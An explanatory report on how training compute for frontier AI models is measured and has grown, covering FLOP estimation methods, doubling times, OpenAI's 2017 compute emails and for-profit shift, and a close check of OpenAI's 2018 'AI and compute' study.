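# Growth in the compute used to train frontier AI models, and how researchers measured progress against it

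## What training compute is and how its growth is measured

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce one AI model. Since about 2012, the training compute of the largest models has grown several-fold each year, and the leading AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on chips. Whether that money is well spent depends on how much buying more compute speeds up AI progress, if it does at all. Researchers have studied this mostly by counting things such as the operations used to train published models, the chips sold, the dollars spent and the errors models make on unseen text. These counts use a few units and estimates that are easy to confuse.

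### Operations, training stages and frontier models

The basic unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so the abbreviations for a chip's speed and a training run's total are almost the same. In 2018, OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

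A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model produces attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward automatically.

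In this report, training compute means the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in the final training run of one model. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the main public datasets on the subject, uses the same definition in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The total excludes the preparatory trial runs that Epoch AI calls "derisking runs".

Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released. Other writers use the term for the most capable models of the day. Under Epoch's definition, a model trained with too little compute to rank in the top five would not count as frontier even if it were the most capable model available, so a trend in "frontier training compute" describes only the largest training runs.

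### Estimating the compute of one run

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, and outsiders then have to work it out. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the reasoning. When the model processes a token, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the result joins a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" costs about 2N operations. Training then needs a "backward pass", which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It computes two sets of quantities, the effect on the error of each parameter and the effect of each intermediate value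 in the network, and each set costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, and the total is 6N per token.

GPT-3, the model OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), makes a convenient example. It had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10¹⁹ gives about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

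The formula omits some computation, mainly part of the "attention" step, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. OpenAI's paper put attention at under 10% of the total for the models it covered, though the share rises with longer texts. A more recent case suggests the error can stay small. Swiss researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their more detailed count in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7% higher.

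The formula is easier to misuse than it was in 2020, partly because many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the network's many parts. For these models, N must be the number of parameters active on each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high.

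The other complication is reinforcement learning. The model has to generate each token (2N) before it trains on it (6N), so a generated token takes roughly 8N operations, and some methods add further passes. An estimate based only on pretraining tokens leaves out this compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the compute used in every stage of training small chess-playing models. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to put into reinforcement learning rose from 5% with a small budget to 32% with a large one. A share that large is too much to leave out of an estimate, though these are toy models and the split at a leading laboratory may be quite different.

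A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, applies this method to the image model iGPT-L, which took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. With the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

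The weak point of this estimate is the assumed utilisation of 30%. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Swiss team measured 20 to 33% for its 70-billion-parameter follow-up model, partly because a limit on electrical power kept the chips from reaching their nominal peak. Assuming 40% for a run that achieved only 20% would give twice the true compute. When both methods are available, researchers can check one against the other. The first Apertus run took around 6 million chip-hours, and at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, its reported total implies a plausible utilisation of about 32%.

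Epoch AI counts operations when it can, and it grades its estimates by how far off they might be. It expects, with 90% confidence, that "confident" estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. Some of the most important models are in the last group, including OpenAI's GPT-4, whose estimate is based on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time.

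### One run, one company, the whole world

Final training runs use only part of the compute that a laboratory buys. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final runs behind released models. Their estimates were 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that were never released. The final runs' share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

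Companies also need compute for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). No single company holds most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. OpenAI was using perhaps 10 to 15% of the chips then in operation.

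A stock of chips determines how many operations can be performed per second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at a third of their peak speed, they could perform in about nine minutes as many operations as GPT-3's training required. Nobody could train GPT-3 that way, because a training run can be split across only so many chips before they slow each other down. In 2018, OpenAI gave such limits on parallel work as a reason for studying compute per model, since they meant that the capacity of the biggest data centre revealed little about how large a model anyone could usefully train.

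### Doubling times, logarithmic charts and Moore's law

Writers express growth in training compute as either a doubling time or a multiple per year. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. When d is short, a small difference in d makes a large difference to the annual growth factor.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Powers of ten per year | Growth over five years |
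|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | about 200,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | about 3,000× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 0.40 | about 100× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | about 6× |

OpenAI's 2018 study found that the compute used in the largest training runs after 2012 doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives nine months for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, for every use and every buyer. A headline that "AI compute doubles every nine months" therefore doesn't contradict the shorter doubling times for training runs.

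The 24-month row is the pace of Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law is the usual yardstick for progress in computing, but it describes transistors, not operations or prices. It is therefore only a rough guide to how training compute would grow if developers kept using the same number of chips for the same length of time and relied on the chips getting better. By OpenAI's count, the compute behind notable AI results grew at about this rate from 1959 to 2012. Growth far above this rate means that developers were also doing something else, such as using more chips or running them for longer.

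Charts of training compute nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. On an ordinary axis, the latest few models would be so much higher than the rest that all earlier models would appear close to zero.

The logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small, but these errors affect an estimated growth rate less than their size suggests. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year for six years, or about 15,600-fold in all. If an analyst's estimate was three times too high for the first model and three times too low for the last, the apparent growth would still be about 3.5-fold a year. A fit through dozens of models would be less affected, provided that the errors were not all of one kind. Estimates accurate to within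 a factor of 3 can therefore support a claim about the long-run trend, but they are much weaker support for a claim that growth slowed last year.

### Why researchers count compute, and what a count can establish

OpenAI's 2018 study named three inputs to AI progress: compute, data and better algorithms. It called compute "unusually quantifiable". Researchers can count the operations used to train a 2012 model and a 2026 model in the same unit, the FLOP, and they have two largely separate ways of doing so. Data can be measured in tokens, but a token of spam counts as much as one from a textbook. Algorithms have no natural unit, and researchers usually measure an improvement by the compute it saves. FLOPs are not fully uniform either, since Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision and counts a 16-bit operation the same as a more demanding 32-bit one.

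Compute is easy to count, but that does not make it the most important of the three factors. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most leading models since, in 2017. OpenAI estimated that the paper's model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. GPT-3 took about forty thousand times as much.

Arguments about compute often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that training compute grew, that capability grew along with it, and that the extra compute caused the gain. The methods above can establish how much compute grew, within known margins of error.

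Testing whether capability rose along with compute requires a measure of capability that stays comparable from year to year. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose, combining many standard tests into a single scale. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. However, when a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test results. A study that included those estimates would find a link between compute and scores partly because Epoch AI had assumed one in making them. Epoch AI labels these estimates and advises leaving them out of such studies.

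It is even harder to establish that compute caused the progress, because developers were improving their algorithms and data at the same time, and comparing the trends cannot separate the effects. Caution is also warranted because the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year only since the arrival of "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. For models without that ability, the rate was 6 points a year. Bengio and colleagues also find that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Much of that is still compute, but a count of pretraining operations would miss it. Better evidence comes from experiments that hold a model's design fixed, vary the compute and measure the error. Formulas fitted to the results are called scaling laws.

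Even firm evidence that more compute causes progress would not show whether progress is speeding up. If each equal step of improvement takes several times as much compute as the one before, a laboratory whose compute grows fivefold a year may make steady progress, while one whose compute stays constant would see progress from this source fade.

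## What OpenAI's leaders worked out about compute in 2017

OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they could not stay at the front of AI research without buying far more compute. At the time, they had a few results from their own experiments, some guesses about rivals' hardware, and a theory of how breakthroughs happen. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws were still more than two years away, and OpenAI did not publish its count of large training runs until 2018.

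In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with about 55 staff. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was a major donor and co-chaired the board with Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Greg Brockman managed the laboratory, and Ilya Sutskever, who had come from Google, led its research. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

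Most of the evidence comes from emails. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and lost in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Court filings made many of the founders' messages public, and OpenAI released more in two posts. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. The two most important documents about compute are a progress update from June 2017 and a memo from July 2017. Both appear, with some names and passages removed, in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

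OpenAI published these emails to show that Musk had known how much money the work would take and had himself wanted a for-profit company, so it had good reason to choose messages that made the need for money look large. Sutskever was writing to ask a donor for hardware. The emails are still strong evidence of what the leaders told each other and why they acted, because the leaders wrote them years before any lawsuit. But their claims about compute need to be checked against what happened.

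### Sutskever's change of emphasis

In February 2016, Sutskever had considered ideas more important than hardware. Musk had written that he was surprised at how long researchers were taking to work out "concepts". Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that such ideas came from top people. He wrote that large computer clusters were well worth getting, "but they play a less important role". He thought computers might also be too slow, but that there was no way to tell.

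OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), a statement signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues, says that OpenAI's leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute. They began calculating how much, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. The statement includes neither the calculation nor the number of operations it produced, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the compute estimate behind the dollar figure.

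Sutskever's update of 12 June 2017 is the earliest of the released emails to set out the new view at length. He wrote that compute could be used to run one big experiment quickly or to run many experiments in parallel, and he credited the first use with 95% of progress. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster had been useful only for running more experiments, which was why a university laboratory could compete with Google. Then several research groups had learned to combine hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) with hundreds of ordinary processors, which let them run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

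Sutskever's main example was a program OpenAI was training to play the video game Dota 2. It learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. Although the program played only the simplified one-against-one game and its neural networks were very small, each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores. Adding machines improved its play. For the full game, with five players on each side, Sutskever expected every experiment to be at least ten times larger.

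The 95% figure looks like an impression, since he gave no count of results to support it. The Dota result is better evidence, because the team had watched performance rise as it added compute. But the Dota program learned by playing against itself, so more compute also gave it more training data. The result alone could not show how much compute would help a program that learns from a fixed collection of pictures or text.

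Musk replied the next morning that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

### The argument of the July memo

On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer email with the subject "The business of building AGI". He began by arguing that the previous five years had shown that neural networks, one of the oldest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had lacked only modern hardware. This went against the common assumption that a problem is hard if clever researchers have failed at it for a long time.

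He also wrote that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, and he called this a fact about human psychology. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were trying and cannot improve on it; if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware therefore limits what researchers can discover, because running a bigger experiment in the same time requires faster chips or more of them working together.

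Sutskever listed no breakthroughs to support his claim, and two famous ones took less than a week to train. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier he helped create, trained in five to six days on two GPUs. The transformer paper came out on the same day as his June update, and its larger model had trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Later models departed from the pattern by taking longer, and pretraining a leading model now takes weeks or months. The looser idea that researchers won't wait indefinitely, and so try only what their hardware can finish, is more plausible, but it gives hardware somewhat less influence over discovery.

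Sutskever pointed to two recent results to show what large clusters could now do. Facebook had trained a large image classifier on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency, a clear example of speeding up one big experiment. Google had used about 100 times the usual compute to search for a better classifier design, work that normally takes up researchers' time. Such a search trains many candidate networks and compares them, so it is closer to the parallel use of compute that he had rated very low a month before.

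He then set out what he believed rivals had:

| Laboratory | GPUs, as Sutskever estimated in July 2017 |
|---|---|
| Google Brain | about 100,000 |
| Facebook AI Research | about 15,000–20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher on some work, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for its Go program, AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600 |

He knew only OpenAI's own figure directly. He began one remark about DeepMind's quotas with "Apparently" and cited no source for the other figures. But the gap with Google was so wide that OpenAI would have been far behind even if his estimate for Google was ten times too high.

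Sutskever saw good reason to believe that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four to five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times, thanks to new chips built to do many operations in parallel. Nvidia's V100, which was new in 2017, had a peak of 125 trillion operations per second for neural networks. The H100, which followed in 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion at the same 16-bit precision. That is about eight times as fast after five years, or 1.5-fold a year, and the H100 was also more expensive. The forecast was much closer to the growth of compute in the largest training runs, which OpenAI later found had been more than tenfold a year, but much of that growth came from developers paying for more chips.

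In the last and boldest step of his argument, Sutskever wrote that history indicated researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days. He compared them to physicists, who would soon understand the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive simulation with many AI agents.

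Sutskever conceded that several key ideas were still missing. Researchers did not know how to make a system use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, become curious, discover underlying causes as a scientist does, or cope with situations unlike its training. These gaps resemble the ones he had listed in 2016, but he was now more confident that hardware would lead researchers to the answers. He said that fast computers were necessary and that slow ones *may* have caused all past failures. Neither statement implies that enough compute will produce the missing ideas, and his only argument for that was the record of the previous few years. A record of successes is weak support because it leaves out ideas that failed even on good hardware.

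The accelerator comparison is also imperfect, because researchers can often test an algorithm on a small model first, whereas a small accelerator cannot reach the energies of a large one. The transformer complicates Sutskever's argument but is also, in a way, its best support. Google's researchers needed only eight GPUs for the main result, well within reach of a university. Small experiments produced the idea, and training GPT-3 on far more hardware then showed how valuable it was.

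### What he asked for

The memo ended with four things OpenAI had to do: have the best AI results each year, increase its GPUs from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Sutskever estimated that the additional GPUs would cost no more than $12 million to buy, or about $2,700 each, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially every year, but he believed that OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion worth of hardware.

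The request for staff does not fit well with the rest of the memo. Sutskever justified it by saying the number of smart people trying out ideas was now the bottleneck. If so, hardware was not OpenAI's only constraint, and perhaps not the main one that month.

He hoped to get the hardware advantage from Cerebras, a startup designing chips for neural networks. If its claims were true, exclusive access to its chips would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone, and he said he had an idea for how to get that access.

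### Karen Hao's account and "OpenAI's Law"

The journalist Karen Hao has reported on an internal study that may lie behind this reasoning. She spent three days at OpenAI's office for "The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world", a profile published in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. According to Hao, the leaders had decided by March 2017 that OpenAI needed more focus, and Brockman and a few colleagues began drafting an internal document on a path to AGI. As they studied trends in the field, they realised that staying a nonprofit was "financially untenable". The compute others were using for breakthrough results was doubling every 3.4 months, and Brockman told Hao that OpenAI would need enough capital to match or exceed that growth "in order to stay relevant".

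The date agrees with OpenAI's own statement that it began its calculations in early 2017. When OpenAI published its count in May 2018, the doubling time was 3.5 months, the number that *On AI and Compute* repeats, and the company later corrected it to 3.4. Hao's profile uses the corrected figure, which the team may not have had in 2017. Neither of Sutskever's emails includes a doubling time for training runs, but his tenfold annual speed-up of hardware is equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months. The similarity may be a coincidence, or he may have seen an early version of the count and attributed to faster chips a trend that owed a lot to bigger budgets.

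In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao reports that the trend was called "OpenAI's Law", after Moore's law. According to Wink's notes on the book, also titled *Empire of AI*, the leaders wanted to follow this law "maniacally", and OpenAI needed more compute than it could afford. Moore's law similarly began as a description of the chip industry and became a target that the industry planned around.

Treating the trend as a target mixes up two arguments for buying compute. The first, that AGI requires a certain number of operations, depends on the calculation that OpenAI has not released. The second is that rivals' compute is growing and OpenAI must keep up. A count of training runs supports only the second, because it measures what laboratories chose to use. A laboratory that buys more chips to keep up also makes the trend steeper for everyone else. In an interview with Bellan (2025), *Karen Hao on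 the Empire of AI*, Hao rejected the idea that OpenAI was responding to something inevitable, objecting that better algorithms could have reduced the amount of compute needed.

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, gave a reason why algorithms alone might not be enough. He warned in an email that Google could easily copy any advance OpenAI published and use it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. This is a good argument against relying on ideas while publishing them all, but it is weaker against a laboratory that keeps its methods secret, as OpenAI increasingly did. Brockman still held to the competitive argument in 2026, when he suggested that the laboratory with the most compute would win in the end, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*.

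Hao has also traced the need for money to Sutskever's convictions. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview from late 2023, Hao said that OpenAI had hired a scientist who believed the techniques for advanced AI already existed and needed only far more data and chips. Sutskever's email of February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, does not fit this account well. The documents suggest that his belief in hardware grew stronger over the next sixteen months, while his team watched its Dota program improve with every machine it added.

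### From a hardware budget to a for-profit company

The day after the July memo, Brockman and Musk discussed it in person. According to Brockman's notes, which he sent to Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Musk told them to do what they needed to do about the GPUs. They also talked about a "reverse merger" with Cerebras, and then about OpenAI's legal structure. Musk thought that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Nine days after the memo, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit in "AI research + hardware" from 2018.

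The sums in the documents rose quickly. In July 2017, Sutskever asked for less than $20 million for the coming year. In August, Zilis reported that Sutskever and Brockman hoped to raise well over $100 million to start with, because they feared the data centre alone would cost that much. When Musk suggested early in 2018 that OpenAI join Tesla, the proposed budget was $1 billion, to increase exponentially. These figures cover different things, but they are hard to reconcile with the later claim that everyone had understood in early 2017 that the work would take billions of dollars a year. The leaders seem to have reached that conclusion in steps.

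The first attempt to form a company failed over control. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared this could give him absolute control of AGI, and Musk ended the talks within minutes. He had already stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, which OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt emphasized in his opening statement at the trial (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman replied to the exchange that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis also passed on word that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Not everyone was yet convinced that a company was the only way to pay for the compute they needed.

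Fundraising seems to have settled the matter. The leaders considered selling a digital currency to the public but dropped the idea. At the end of January 2018, Brockman told Musk that wealthy people had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. He wanted to build custom AI hardware and a massive data centre within three years, but the same email includes the line "Try our best to remain a non-profit". Karpathy told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale with its existing funding, and he suggested Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk left the board in February. In total, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

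On 26 December 2018, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." His warning did not prompt OpenAI's change of structure, because Altman had sent him a term sheet for a new investment vehicle, OpenAI LP, four months earlier. Nine days before the warning, Altman had also told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

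OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Tech Brew's *OpenAI, You've Changed* (2019) explained the change by saying OpenAI had learned that changing the course of humanity takes investors as well as donors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. In October, Vanian (2019) reported Altman's view that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised".

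Judging by the 2017 emails, compute was a main reason for the change, but the leaders had others. OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 gives the company's purpose as scaling investment in "compute and talent". Brockman had complained in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, and Hao told Big Think that the new structure's main immediate effect was higher compensation. In their September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had let the prospect of personal financial return drive their decisions. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a 2017 journal entry that read "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

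### How the forecasts and the budget turned out

Sutskever attached dates to many of his predictions, which makes it possible to check his judgement about what compute would bring.

| Forecast in the June and July emails | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Program wins at one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat the best players on 11 August 2017 |
| Complete solution to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier) | August 2017 | New attacks kept defeating published defences for years |
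| Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates balls | December 2017 | Altman still listed all three as plans in December 2018; OpenAI showed the cube in October 2019 |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | July 2020 | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | An OpenAI system solved every problem at the 2025 world finals for university teams |
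| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | AI systems had done so by 2026 |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not achieved by the end of 2026 |

The Dota forecast was off by only a month, and the team could already see performance rising on that project. Forecasts tended to have worse timing the further they were from OpenAI's experiments at the time. The chatbot prediction was arguably the best of the three-year ones, since GPT-3 was writing coherent paragraphs by mid-2020, although the public had to wait for ChatGPT. The predicted advances in programming and mathematics came five or six years late. A sceptic in 2020 could fairly have said that almost all of the memo's predictions had failed, but by 2026 many of them had come true.

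Sutskever also wrongly expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by training agents against one another in simulated worlds, and the July memo doesn't mention learning from large amounts of text. Brodsky, in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, reports Hao's view that the transformer made the leaders' belief in scale workable. OpenAI had become better at training large models, so it could use the transformer when another laboratory invented it. That is some support for buying hardware before knowing what to run on it, but it is only one case, and laboratories that made the same bet and gained nothing would have left fewer emails to study.

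The 2017 budget was much too low. Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's computing costs had been about $30 million in 2017 and would reach $50 billion in 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). That is about 1,700-fold growth in nine years, or 2.3-fold a year. The 2026 figure is five times what Sutskever had expected all the hardware for AGI to cost. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI rents much of its compute and uses a large part of it to serve customers. But if research and development take about half of the spending, as they did in 2025, one year of research would still cost more than twice Sutskever's estimate.

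Much of the error probably came from the forecast about chips. If hardware had become ten times faster every year at a similar price, OpenAI could have increased its compute enormously on a modest budget, and $10 billion might have seemed more than enough. Chips improved far more slowly, so OpenAI had to buy or rent many more of them. In October 2025 it agreed to deploy hundreds of thousands of chips from a single supplier, AMD, in a deal that Fortune (2025) valued at tens of billions of dollars.

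## OpenAI's 2018 study of the largest training runs

On 16 May 2018, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, a blog post with one chart, a short argument and an appendix of worked calculations. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total rise of more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI's leaders had been planning around this trend since 2017.

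### How Amodei and Hernandez counted

The chart has 15 results. The earliest are image classifiers from 2012, including AlexNet. Systems for speech recognition, translation and video games come next. The latest are AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi. Google's sister company DeepMind announced both in late 2017.

Amodei and Hernandez wanted results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and gave enough information to estimate that compute. They set no threshold for fame or for compute and published no list of rejected candidates, so nobody else can repeat the selection exactly.

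When a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations. Otherwise they worked from chip time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. For AlexNet they did both. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and one forward pass on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Each pair is two operations, and a factor of three covers the forward and backward passes together:

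1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's own answer is 0.0054, presumably from less rounded inputs. The second method starts from AlexNet's five to six days on two gaming cards, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × ⅓ ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two estimates agree closely because the GPUs actually ran at about 31% of their peak. The appendix has four more results calculated using both methods.

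| Result | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images, 2012) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation, 2014) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images, 2014) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech, 2015) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (2016) | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is about 40%, so the authors' stated aim of being right within a factor of 2 to 3 looks cautious for these five. They assumed 50% utilisation for DeepSpeech2 instead of 33%; Amodei had led that project, so he was in a position to know the right figure. In most cases they also checked their numbers with the people who had done the work.

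Some other points on the chart are less certain. Google's translation system is plotted at 79 petaflop/s-days, but the published training run accounts for only about 2.5. Google's production version had used far more data, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed it took 10 to 100 times as much compute. They multiplied the published figure by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, which could be three times too high or too low. The appendix has no calculation for AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on the chart.

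### Checking the headline

A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, since 2¹⁸ is 262,144. At 3.4 months each, 18.2 doublings take about 62 months. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in September 2012 and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 61 months later, so the total and the doubling time are consistent.

OpenAI later corrected the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months, apparently to fix a rounding error. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, reproduces the original chart caption, which gives the fitted line a doubling time of 3.43 months. OpenAI also changed the Moore's law doubling time it used for comparison from 18 months to two years, which reduced the growth Moore's law would have given over the period from 12-fold to 7-fold.

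Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four eras according to how many chips researchers could use at once.

| Era | Typical hardware for a large run | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Few researchers used GPUs | Too few for most results on the chart |
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 GPUs, each rated at 1–2 trillion operations a second | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014–2016 | 10–100 GPUs, each rated at 5–10 trillion | 0.1–10 |
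| 2016–2017 | Larger clusters, some with chips made for neural networks | Up to about 1,900 |

In the third era, researchers who used many chips usually gave each one a copy of the network and a share of the training examples, but adding chips beyond a certain number brought little benefit. Researchers then worked around this limit by training on far more examples between updates of the network, training thousands of candidate designs side by side, and having programs play huge numbers of games against themselves.

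Growth was much less steady than the 3.4-month doubling time suggests, because that figure averages two periods with very different rates. From AlexNet to DeepSpeech2 in December 2015, the compute used in the largest run with a published calculation grew about 55-fold, doubling roughly every seven months. From DeepSpeech2 to AlphaGo Zero, it grew about 6,000-fold in 22 months, doubling in less than two months on average.

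### How much the answer depends on the choice of runs

Picking results because they used a lot of compute is a reasonable way to measure the size of the largest runs. However, the resulting line follows the upper edge of the field, so one very large project can move it a long way, and it does not show how much compute a typical project used.

The 300,000-fold figure depends entirely on AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero provides little independent confirmation, because it came from the same laboratory two months later. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013, lowers the early end of the trend line. It used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about a two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used the year before, so it seems not to have met the condition of using a lot of compute for its time.

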